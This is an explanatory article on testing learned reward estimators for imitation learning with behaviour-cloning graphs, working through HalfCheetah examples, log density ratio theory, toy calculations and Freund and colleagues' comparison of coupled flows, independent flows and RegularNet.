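# Testing learned rewards on behaviour-cloning trajectories

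## What is a learned reward, and why test it without reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, so researchers fit a model to data, usually recordings of an expert at the task or people's judgements of which of two attempts was better, and use the model's output as the reward. Such a model is called a reward estimator, and its output is a learned reward.

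A learned reward can be wrong in ways that do not show during fitting. Researchers usually test it by training an agent on it and measuring how well the agent does. This is slow, and it makes faults in the reward hard to separate from faults in the training. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023) proposed a quicker check, the "BC graph", in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*. It plots the scores a learned reward gives to saved trajectories of imitating agents against the scores those trajectories earn in the environment.

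### States, actions and returns

HalfCheetah, a common benchmark, is a simulated two-dimensional robot with two legs that has to run to the right. The documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, gives the details of the current version. The state, meaning what the agent observes at one moment, consists of 17 numbers: eight positions and joint angles and nine velocities. An action is a set of six torques, each between −1 and 1, on the thighs, shins and feet. The agent picks a new action every 0.05 seconds, and the environment pays

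$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2,$$

which is forward speed minus a small charge for effort. A cheetah that moves at 5 metres per second with every torque at half strength gets 5 − 0.1 × (6 × 0.25) = 4.85 for that step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and never ends early, even if the robot lands on its back, so the same pace kept up throughout would earn 4,850. The charge for effort can never exceed 0.6 per step, so a high score means, near enough, that the robot ran fast.

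An agent's policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines a trajectory as an ordered list of state-action pairs. For HalfCheetah, this is the record of one run. A trajectory's true return is the sum of the environment's rewards along it, and its learned return is the sum or average of the learned reward over the same steps.

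Training algorithms usually maximise a slightly different sum, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the rule by which one state follows another.

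### Copying the expert

With recordings of an expert at hand, one can skip the reward altogether. Behaviour cloning (BC) treats the expert's state-action pairs as a supervised learning problem and looks for the policy that makes the expert's actions most likely:

$$\max_\pi \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Cloning needs no contact with the environment during training, but this also causes its main weakness. A cloned cheetah makes a small mistake and ends up in a posture slightly unlike any in the recordings. It has less relevant data for that posture, so it makes a larger mistake, and the errors compound until it has left the expert's path for good. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) points out that nothing in the data teaches the policy how to recover.

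The damage can be severe. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) compares several methods trained on four expert trajectories of HalfCheetah, with only every twentieth step kept. The cloned policy had an average true return of −62, which is worse than standing still. AIRL, an adversarial method of the kind explained in the next paragraphs, reached 8,043 on the same data. With eight times as many demonstrations, cloning still reached only 872. DAgger, a form of cloning in which the expert also supplies the right action for states the learner itself reaches, scored 8,418. So supervised copying works well enough when the data cover the states the learner will reach.

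### Getting a reward out of demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, then trains an agent on that function. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Maximum-entropy methods add a rule for choosing among the candidates. Classical inverse reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, because it runs reinforcement learning again each time it revises the reward.

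Adversarial imitation avoids the inner loop. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as a cycle. The current policy runs in the environment and produces trajectories. A classifier, the discriminator, then learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. The discriminator's output becomes the reward for a round of reinforcement learning, which improves the policy a little, and the cycle repeats.

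What the discriminator estimates has an exact form. Write $\rho_E(s,a)$ for how often the expert visits a state-action pair and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for how often the agent does. With equal amounts of data from both, the best possible classifier gives the pair a probability $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$ of coming from the expert, and therefore

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

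The right-hand side is the log density ratio. Suppose a stride makes up 2% of the expert's steps and 0.5% of the agent's. Then $D$ is 0.8 and the log ratio is log 4, about 1.39. A stumble with the percentages swapped has a log ratio of −1.39. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses the log ratio directly as the reward. Other methods transform it first, sometimes in odd ways. In FAIRL, a variant that Ghasemipour's team introduced, the reward is highest for steps that the expert takes only about 37% as often as the agent.

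### Why the log density ratio works as a reward

The justification starts from a simple observation, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also uses. Reward depends only on the state and the action. An agent that visits state-action pairs about as often as the expert does will therefore collect about the same return, whatever the true reward may be. Imitation becomes a matter of bringing $\rho_\pi$ close to $\rho_E$. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

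$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}.$$

To turn this into reinforcement learning takes one identity, which Ghasemipour and colleagues derive in an appendix. For any function $h$ of state and action, and episodes of equal length $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t h(s_t,a_t)\Big] = T\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\big[h(s,a)\big].$$

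This is bookkeeping: adding $h$ up along the agent's trajectories comes to the same as averaging it over the pairs that the agent visits and multiplying by the number of steps. Now let $h$ be the log density ratio. The average on the right is then the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\rho_E(s_t,a_t)}{\rho_\pi(s_t,a_t)}\Big] = -\,T\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E).$$

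The left-hand side is the expected return of an agent whose reward is the log density ratio. Raising this return proportionally lowers the divergence from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues give the version for discounted, infinite-horizon tasks, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$.

One step needs more care. An ordinary reward stays put while the policy changes, but this one has $\rho_\pi$ inside it. Differentiating the divergence with respect to the policy's parameters gives

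$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{s,a} \nabla\rho_\pi(s,a)\left[\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)} + 1\right].$$

The "+1" comes from the reward's dependence on the policy. It drops out because frequencies always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. The remaining gradient is the one reinforcement learning would follow if the reward were a fixed function. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works through the same algebra for a language model that learns from a teacher model. The two gradients match only at the current policy. Once the policy changes, the ratio is out of date and the discriminator has to be trained again.

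An adversarial method therefore produces a series of rewards, each fitted to the agent at that point in training. If training works perfectly, the agent ends up matching the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and the reward is zero for everything either of them does. For this reason, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, treat the final reward of such methods as useless for training a new policy from scratch, and propose a method that yields one fixed reward function instead.

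All of this applies to the exact ratio, which in practice can only be estimated. The estimate uses a handful of demonstrations in place of $\rho_E$, and the discriminator gets only a few updates per cycle, although the theory assumes full optimisation. The equivalence with KL minimisation may not hold for such an estimate, so the estimate needs to be tested.

### Training an agent as the test

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's true return. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) still describe this as the prevalent method in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. In a typical experiment, Ni and colleagues took rewards learned from a single expert trajectory and trained a new agent on each until it stopped improving. On HalfCheetah, where the expert's true return was about 12,400, agents trained on rewards from their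 own method reached 1.02 times that return, compared with 0.96 times for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and −0.03 times for AIRL.

Such numbers show whether the reward produces a good agent, which is what most users care about, but obtaining them takes a lot of computation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the procedure the "rollout method" and times it on a toy task in which a point accelerates left or right along a line. One training run took 16 minutes, and three runs for each of five rewards took over four hours. A rough version of the paper's alternative, the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions directly, took 17 seconds. The usual robot benchmarks require more computation. Freund and colleagues trained each agent for 80 rounds of 4,000 steps, with five random seeds on each of five tasks, for a total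 of eight million steps per reward variant. For large language models, Wang and colleagues consider the computation needed to retrain for each candidate reward prohibitive.

The test also makes errors in both directions. Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when the learned reward is right but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. Brittle algorithms, badly chosen settings and bad luck can all cause this. Published results for AIRL on HalfCheetah illustrate how hard such cases are to diagnose. Ghasemipour's team got a return of 8,043, while Ni's team, after what they call "tremendous tuning", never got an AIRL agent above 19% of the expert's return. The two set-ups differed in several ways (for example, Ni's team let the reward depend only on the state), and the final returns do not show which differences mattered.

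A false positive is a wrong reward that leads to good behaviour because the test environment never exposes the mistake. Gleave's team illustrate it with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned the order A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. They construct a similar case on a small grid with a cliff, where two reward functions lead to the same best route when every move succeeds but to different routes when the agent may slip.

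How much a false positive matters depends on what the reward is for. Confusing B and C does no harm if the goal is a policy for this environment. It may do great harm if the reward will be reused elsewhere or used to train another agent, even in the same environment. Gleave's team trained two versions of AIRL in a maze task. The agents trained alongside the rewards reached true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as an agent trained on the true reward (−5.2). New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards in the same maze reached only −27 and −31. The team's explanation is that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original agents made but poor on those a new agent passes through while learning.

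### Scoring recorded trajectories

The alternative is to check, without reinforcement learning, whether the learned reward ranks behaviour correctly. One computes the learned return and the true return of each trajectory in a recorded set, then checks whether trajectories with higher true returns also tend to have higher learned returns. The BC graph shows this comparison for trajectories from a behaviour-cloning run.

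Three coefficients, each ranging from −1 to 1, measure the agreement between learned and true returns. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, and multiplying the learned returns by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change it. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on how the returns order the trajectories. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of trajectory pairs on which the two returns agree about which trajectory is better, minus the share on which they disagree. If four cheetah runs have true returns of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 and learned returns of 1, 4, 9 and 100, both rank correlations equal 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.82.

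Any such comparison needs the true return, and so a true reward that can be computed. HalfCheetah has one because its designers wrote it down. No such formula exists for driving or for the behaviour of a language model, which is why people learn rewards for these tasks. Gleave and colleagues accept that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest that the makers of a benchmark could train a stand-in on a large set of human data and use it to judge rewards learned from less data. Without such a stand-in, a researcher can check on HalfCheetah whether a method of learning rewards gives sensible scores, but then has to trust the reward it learns for a task where nobody can check it.

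## How is a behaviour-cloning graph made and read?

Adversarial imitation produces a long series of learned rewards, one for each stage of the agent's training. Testing these rewards without reinforcement learning requires a stand-in for the agent that starts out incompetent and improves in small steps until it is close to the expert. Freund and colleagues use a behaviour-cloning run as the stand-in. The clone can barely move early in training, but with enough demonstrations it ends up running about as well as the expert.

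### Making the graph

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train one clone on ample expert data. Every few iterations, run the half-trained clone for an episode in the environment and save the trajectory with its true return. This gives N saved runs, or "rollouts".
2. Train the reward estimator as a reinforcement-learning run would train it, with a single expert trajectory on one side and the saved rollouts, in order, in place of the agent's data. Keep a copy after each update. This gives N estimators.
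3. Use estimator $i$ to score rollout $i$, which gives that rollout's learned return.
4. Plot the N learned returns against the N true returns.

All the plotted trajectories come from the clone at some stage of its training, not from the demonstrations, so the graph shows how estimators score imperfect imitations. Each point also comes from a different estimator, so the graph does not show one fixed reward function.

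The clone gets more expert data than the estimator because a clone trained on very few demonstrations would probably plateau far below the expert's performance and supply only bad trajectories. The estimator gets only one expert trajectory because Freund's team want to imitate from a single trajectory, and the test is meant to resemble that use.

The timing also resembles a real run. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, the team updates the estimator every 1,000 environment steps, using ten batches of 100 state-action pairs. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so one saved rollout holds as much new data as an agent would collect between two updates. The team's HalfCheetah analysis has N = 375, slightly more than the 320 updates in one of its real runs.

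### What a perfect estimator would show

Suppose that estimator $i$ is exact, meaning that it outputs $\log(\rho_E/\rho_i)$ for every state-action pair, where $\rho_i$ is the distribution of pairs that the clone visits at save $i$. The average of this quantity over the clone's own steps is minus the KL divergence, by the identity in the previous section. The expected learned return of rollout $i$ is then

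$$-\,T\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i \,\|\, \rho_E).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this expectation never exceeds zero. The graph should start well below zero and rise to zero as the clone becomes more like the expert.

A toy version makes the shape concrete. Let a single number $x$, some feature of the stride, describe each step. The expert's $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the clone's follows one with mean $m$ and variance 1. The log density ratio at $x$ is

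$$-\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-m)^2}{2} = \frac{m^2}{2} - m x.$$

On the clone's own steps, $x$ averages $m$, so the average score is $m^2/2 - m^2 = -m^2/2$. In this example, the clone's mean $m$ moves through 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1 during training, and the true return is 5,000 − 1,000$m$.

| Clone's mean | True return | Average score per step | Learned return over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | −4.5 | −4,500 |
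| 2 | 3,000 | −2 | −2,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | −0.5 | −500 |
| 0 (same as expert) | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 6,000 | −0.5 | −500 |

The points rise up to the expert's level, but not in a straight line. The true return increases by 1,000 from each save to the next, while the score per step improves by 2.5, then 1.5, then 0.5. An exact estimator therefore gives a graph that is steep on the left and flattens near the expert. Over these four points, both rank correlations are 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.96, so a somewhat low Pearson correlation does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

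In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measured how far a clone was from the expert as its return changed on Walker2d, a two-legged robot that has to walk without falling. They trained the clone on 500 expert trajectories of 500 steps each. At many points during training, they estimated the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, between the clone's trajectories and the expert's. The distance fell as the average true return rose, whether the clone trained on the likelihood of the expert's actions or on squared error. This supports the expected shape of the graph, but only indirectly, because Hellinger distance is not KL divergence and the study compared whole trajectories, while the estimator scores single state-action pairs.

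The log density ratio's ceiling of zero does not apply to every reward. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), an older method, uses $\log D$, the logarithm of the discriminator's output, as its reward. When the agent matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, so an exact GAIL graph rises to log ½, about −0.69 per step. FAIRL's reward does have a ceiling of zero. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that its expected value on the agent's own data is proportional to minus the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi)$.

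AIRL's original discriminator has a built-in reward term, and Ni and colleagues argue that with this discriminator the method does not minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E)$. If an ordinary discriminator reaches the exact ratio, the zero ceiling applies to its output, but the ceiling is not guaranteed to apply to AIRL's built-in reward term.

### The fall beyond expert level

The last clone in the table earns 1,000 more than the expert, yet its score drops to −0.5. This is correct for imitation, because the log density ratio measures how much a clone differs from the expert, whether its true return is higher or lower. A clone with mean −1 differs from the expert exactly as much as a clone with mean 1 does.

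Freund's team find such a fall on HalfCheetah and count it in the estimator's favour, because it begins just past expert level, where the clone does well in the environment but no longer behaves like the expert. They attribute this divergence to cloning's tendency to overfit. They also use the result to criticise imitation papers that present a slightly higher final return as an advantage over rival methods, which they say is common. They argue that once an agent has reached expert level, doing better than the expert is no longer imitation.

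For someone who wants a reward that captures the task itself, however, a reward that falls when the cheetah runs faster is a flaw, even if it estimates the log density ratio perfectly.

The fall also affects any summary statistic. Over all five points of the toy example, the Pearson correlation is 0.86 and Spearman's is 0.82, even though the estimator is exact. It helps to mark the expert's true return on the horizontal axis and compute the correlation only up to that mark. A fall that starts well short of the mark is more worrying, because an exact estimator would produce one only if the clone were getting better at the task while becoming less like the expert.

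Similarly, vertical scatter, where points have equal true returns but very different learned returns, may reflect different ways of running rather than noise in the estimator. Suppose a second feature of the stride has no effect on the true return. The expert averages 0 on it and a clone averages 2, while the clone matches the expert on the first feature. Both earn a true return of 5,000, but an exact estimator gives the clone −2 per step.

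### How practical estimators depart from the exact ratio

In the algorithm that Freund's team test, the agent's side of the comparison comes from a buffer that keeps past experience. If the estimator for the graph trains the same way, estimator $i$ compares the expert with a mixture $\rho_{\text{mix}}$ of rollouts 1 to $i$, and not with rollout $i$ alone. The expected score per step becomes

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i \,\|\, \rho_E) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_i \,\|\, \rho_{\text{mix}}).$$

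The additional term is a bonus for being unlike the earlier rollouts. It is zero for the first rollout and at most $\log i$ for rollout $i$, because that rollout makes up a share $1/i$ of the mixture. In the toy example, the scores change from −4.5, −2, −0.5, 0 and −0.5 to about −4.50, −1.89, −0.15, 0.60 and 0.32. The clone that matches the expert still scores highest, but scores are no longer capped at zero. With 375 rollouts, the bonus could in principle reach 5.9 per step, so an abrupt change in the clone's behaviour can raise its score without bringing it closer to the expert.

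An unknown constant causes a different problem. Freund's estimator learns a function $x(s,a)$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[x] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[e^{x}],$$

a formula for the KL divergence due to Donsker and Varadhan, and then uses $-x$ as the reward. Adding a constant $C$ to $x$ raises both terms by $C$ and leaves their difference unchanged. The best $x$ is therefore $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E) + C$ for any $C$ at all, and the data cannot determine which. In ordinary training this is harmless as long as all episodes have the same length, since every trajectory gains or loses the same amount. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise notes, for a related loss, that a constant offset has no effect on the policy's optimisation.

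The constant $C$ can matter on a BC graph because each point comes from a different estimator, which may have a different $C$. For example, the clones with means 1 and 0 have exact scores of −0.5 and 0. If the reward's offset drifts down by 1 between those two saves, the plotted scores become −0.5 and −1, so the graph falls where it should rise. Over 1,000 steps, the drift lowers the learned return by 1,000. An ordinary discriminator trained on equal amounts of data from both sides has no free constant, because its best output is the log ratio itself. Freund's estimator is the difference between two density models (the "coupled flows" of the paper's title), and the team can add a loss that fits each model to its own data. Exact models would make $C$ zero, so this loss should limit the drift.

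On robots whose episodes end when they fall, such as Walker2d, adding a constant to the reward matters even when only one reward is considered. A positive constant rewards the agent for staying upright, whatever else it does. Plotting the sum instead of the average also changes the graph on these robots, whereas on HalfCheetah it only rescales the axis.

Freund's team also limit each step's reward to between −6 and 6 by passing it through a squashing function, $6\tanh(x/15)$, because the estimated divergence can explode when the agent and the expert have no behaviour in common. In the toy example, clones with means 4 and 5 have exact scores of −8 and −12.5, but a reward cut off at −6 would put both between −5 and −6. A flat stretch at the far left of a graph may therefore come from the limit on the reward rather than from the estimator being unable to distinguish bad behaviour from very bad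 behaviour.

### When the clone's training is erratic

According to Freund's team, how informative the graph is depends on how erratic the clone's training was and how well the iteration number, the cloning loss and the true return correspond during training. They chose HalfCheetah for their illustration because the three mostly correspond there.

Interpreting the graph requires the iteration number, the cloning loss and the true return. The iteration number fixes the order in which the estimator receives its data, and the test assumes that this order resembles an agent gradually improving. The cloning loss measures how well the clone predicts the expert's actions. The horizontal axis shows the true return. If clones with lower loss often have lower returns, moving right along the graph no longer corresponds to progress in cloning.

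The true return can change sharply while the cloning loss barely moves. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained clones under about the easiest conditions they could arrange, with 900 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic expert and a network large enough to represent it. On Walker2d, the true return could still change by more than half of its maximum from one gradient step to the next, while the cloning loss changed by less than 1% of its range. Compounding errors are again the cause. Each gradient step makes a small random change to the weights, which barely affects any single action, but the robot's movements amplify the difference over hundreds of time steps until one clone keeps walking and another with nearly the same weights falls over.

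A BC graph from such a run would still have correct coordinates, since each point's learned and true returns come from the same trajectory. But the order of the trajectories is a problem, because an estimator that trains on a good walk, then a fall, then another good walk does not get the slow improvement assumed in the test. With a buffer, the novelty bonus also jumps around.

In the Walker2d run described above, Foster and colleagues found that the loss on held-out expert data tracked the true return closely when the clone was trained with a likelihood loss, and less closely when it was trained with squared error. With squared error, one cluster of policies had nearly the same loss but widely varying returns.

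Averaging the clone's weights over recent training steps works better. Block and colleagues measured the range of the return during the middle half of training, as a fraction of the expert's return. Averaging cut this range from 0.19 to 0.03 for their standard network on Walker2d, and from 0.56 to 0.10 for a transformer, a larger kind of network that also takes past steps into account. Anyone making a BC graph on an unstable robot could save rollouts from the averaged clone instead of the raw one. On two other benchmark robots, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, the swings were much milder even without averaging.

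HalfCheetah is not a safe choice in every set-up, though. Block's team could not get a HalfCheetah clone to reach the maximum return, whereas the clone in Freund's experiment outperformed its expert. The two teams used different experts and data. If a clone stalls below expert level, its graph cannot show how the estimator scores near-expert behaviour or whether the fall occurs where it should.

### Scoring every rollout with every estimator

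The BC graph uses only N of the N × N possible scores, those in which estimator $i$ scores rollout $i$. In a grid with a row for each estimator and a column for each rollout, these scores form the diagonal. Freund's team also show a fuller version, which they call a two-dimensional analysis. They take the first and every 25th of the 375 estimators and plot each one's scores for all the rollouts against the true returns.

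In the toy example, an exact estimator for a clone with mean $m_i$ gives a rollout with mean $m_j$ an average score of $m_i^2/2 - m_i m_j$. This formula gives every entry in the grid. The diagonal is in bold.

| Estimator fitted to clone with mean | Rollout with mean 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **−4.5** | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | −4 | **−2** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | **−0.5** | 0.5 | 1.5 |
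| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | **−0.5** |

The estimator in the top row has been trained only to separate the expert from a very poor clone. It gives its highest score, 7.5, to the clone that overshoots the expert, because that clone is the least like the poor one. Freund's team see this pattern with their own estimator on HalfCheetah, where only the later estimators discourage the agent from going beyond expert level.

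In the bottom row, the worst rollout gets the best score. An estimator that compares the expert only with the current clone favours whatever the clone does too rarely. Here the clone too rarely produces high values, so the score keeps rising with the rollout's mean, even past the expert's. Adding a buffer of old rollouts largely fixes this. If the last estimator compares the expert with an even mixture of all five clones, its scores across the row are about −3.68, −1.61, −0.23, 0.39 and 0.32, which rise up to the expert and then dip slightly.

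Off-diagonal scores are less informative about training because an agent mostly never receives them. In an adversarial run, estimator $i$ rewards the policy at stage $i$. By the time the agent runs nearly as well as the expert, the first estimator is no longer in use, so it matters little that it would have rewarded overshooting too highly. Freund's team still find these scores interesting because they show what an estimator had learned at a given point.

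Scores just beside the diagonal matter more than those far from it. When the policy changes a little between two updates, the same estimator scores the old and new behaviour, so the agent's incentive is the slope along a row. For an exact estimator, this slope equals the diagonal's slope at the same point because, as the previous section showed, the reward's dependence on the policy drops out of the gradient. In the row for mean 1, for example, each unit of improvement adds 1 to the score, and $-m^2/2$ changes at the same rate at that point. If the constant drifts, the two slopes differ, because the drift affects the diagonal but cancels within a row. Scoring a few neighbouring rollouts with the same estimator therefore helps check whether a bump on the BC graph is real, and it takes little compute.

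### What the test needs and what it saves

The test needs enough expert trajectories to train a clone that gets close to the expert, even if the estimator uses only one of them. It also needs an environment to run the clone in and a true reward for the horizontal axis. Once the rollouts and their true returns are saved, the test no longer needs the environment or the reward formula.

The first BC graph saves fewer environment steps than one might expect. On HalfCheetah, its 375 rollouts take 375,000 steps, while one of the team's reinforcement-learning runs trains on 320,000. Each run also uses another 800,000 steps for evaluation, because the agent is evaluated over ten episodes after every 4,000 training steps. The saving grows when several graphs reuse the same rollouts. Comparing six estimators by training agents, with five random seeds each, takes 30 runs and 9.6 million training steps,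 while six BC graphs can share the same 375,000 steps.

The test also avoids most of the computation of a reinforcement-learning run. The reinforcement-learning algorithm in these experiments updates its networks about once per environment step, or roughly 320,000 times per run. The estimator behind a BC graph needs 375 updates of ten small batches each, about 3,750 batches in all, and the clone has to be trained once. Freund's team therefore recommend the graph as a "quick sanity test" of an estimator's quality. Because the graph depends on a single cloning run, it would make sense to use some of the saved computation to train a second or third clone and check whether the graph keeps its shape.

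## What did the original experiments find?

Freund and colleagues published BC graphs for three reward estimators on HalfCheetah and also trained agents on each kind of reward. They conclude that the graph is mainly useful for predicting failure. If it has no upward trend at all, an agent trained on that kind of reward will usually fail. A rising graph does not guarantee success, and they write that "many estimators" produce a perfect graph and then fail completely in reinforcement learning.

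All three estimators are meant to estimate the log density ratio. The first separately fits one density model to the expert and another to the agent. The second trains the same two models together. The third, RegularNet, uses an ordinary neural network and no density models.

### Two separate density models

The most direct way to estimate $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ is to estimate each density and subtract the logarithms. This takes a model that outputs actual densities, and a normalizing flow is such a model. It learns an invertible function $f$ that turns a data point $u$ into simple noise, usually from a standard normal distribution with density $p_Z$. The density of the data point is then

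$$\log p(u) = \log p_Z(f(u)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\right|.$$

The first term is the log density of the noise value, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $u$. For example, if $f(u) = (u-2)/3$, then $u$ is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, and the correction is −log 3.

Freund's team use a single-layer masked autoregressive flow. On HalfCheetah, each state-action pair has 23 numbers (17 for the state, six for the action). The flow goes through them in order, rescaling and shifting each one by amounts that a neural network computes from the numbers before it. The team suspect that more powerful flows would overfit more easily on so few demonstrations.

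In the independent version, one flow learns from the expert's pairs and the other from the agent's, each by maximum likelihood. The reward for a pair is the expert flow's log density minus the agent flow's. Each flow therefore has to score every pair, including pairs unlike any in its own training data.

Suppose, for example, that one of the 23 numbers has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 in the expert's data, and that a clumsy agent reaches a value of 3. If the expert flow has learned a standard deviation of 0.1, its log density at 3 is about −449. If it has learned 0.12, the log density is about −311. At a typical expert value of 0.1, the two log densities differ by only 0.03. A small error in the learned standard deviation therefore barely affects the reward on the expert's steps but changes the agent's reward by 137 points per step.

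Freund's team attribute the independent flows' poor graph partly to this problem, and cite earlier findings that flows in particular perform poorly on unfamiliar data.

### Coupling the flows

The second estimator maximises the Donsker–Varadhan formula from the previous section, whose largest possible value is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) = \sup_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[x(s,a)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big].$$

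The maximum runs over all functions $x$ of state and action. To see why it equals the divergence, reweight the expert's distribution by $e^x$ and rescale it so that it sums to one:

$$\rho_x = \frac{\rho_E\, e^{x}}{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[e^{x}]}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[x] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[e^{x}] = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_x).$$

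The last term is a divergence and therefore nonnegative, so the left-hand side cannot exceed $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$. The two are equal only when the reweighted expert distribution equals the agent's, so the best $x$ is $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$ plus an arbitrary constant, and the reward is $-x$.

The coupled method sets $x = \log p_\psi - \log q_\phi$, where $p_\psi$ is the agent's flow and $q_\phi$ the expert's, and trains both flows to maximise the formula. The first term evaluates both flows on the agent's steps, and the second evaluates both on the expert's. Training therefore corrects the expert's flow on the agent's data, which never happens in the independent version.

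Three further components matter for the results. The first is the squashing function described in the previous section, which keeps $x$ between −6 and 6. Because it is part of the formula, it affects both how the flows learn and the reward the agent receives. If the agent and the expert have no steps in common, the true divergence is infinite. Without squashing, training could then raise the formula's value without limit by pushing $x$ up on the agent's steps and down on the expert's. With squashing, the value can't go above 12.

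The second component is the extra loss that fits each flow to its own data. It conflicts slightly with the squashing function, which multiplies its input by 0.4 near zero, so the flows' log densities have to differ by about 2.5 for $x$ to equal 1. When the true log ratio is 1, the extra loss pulls that difference back towards 1. The trained reward is therefore a compromise between the two, even with unlimited data. In practice, Freund's team found that the method was not very sensitive to the weight of the extra loss, which they varied between 0 and 1.

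The third is smoothing, which multiplies every number in a state-action pair by a random factor before each update. At the team's usual setting, the factor lies between 0.75 and 1.25.

### RegularNet

RegularNet replaces the difference between the two flows with a standard feed-forward network that takes a state-action pair and outputs $x$ directly. It uses the same Donsker–Varadhan formula for training. This resembles MINE, an older method that uses the formula to estimate how much information two variables share.

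With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimisation, RegularNet would learn the same log ratio as the coupled flows, up to the constant. Any difference between them comes from how they behave with one expert trajectory and a limited number of updates. The coupled flows restrict $x$ to a difference between the logs of two normalised densities (before squashing), a restriction that RegularNet doesn't have.

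### The graphs beside the training results

The graph for the coupled flows rises and then falls once the clone goes beyond expert level. The team describes RegularNet's graph as good too. They call the graph for the independent flows "quite lacking" and say an agent with this reward would have no incentive to make any progress.

The training runs used one expert trajectory and five random seeds on each of five robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid. The table gives the average true return at the end of training, scaled so that the expert scores 1. In cells with two numbers, the first is without smoothing and the second is with it.

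| Reward | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled flows | 1.122 | 0.854 | 1.095 | 0.986 | 1.004 | 1.012 |
| Coupled flows, no squashing | −0.056 | −0.002 | −0.411 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −0.091 |
| RegularNet | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.149 / 0.152 | 0.185 / 0.169 | 0.291 / 0.289 | 0.357 / 0.340 | 0.196 / 0.190 |
| Independent flows, squashed | 0.642 / 0.611 | 0.000 / 0.011 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.138 / 0.001 | 0.012 / 0.012 | 0.158 / 0.127 |
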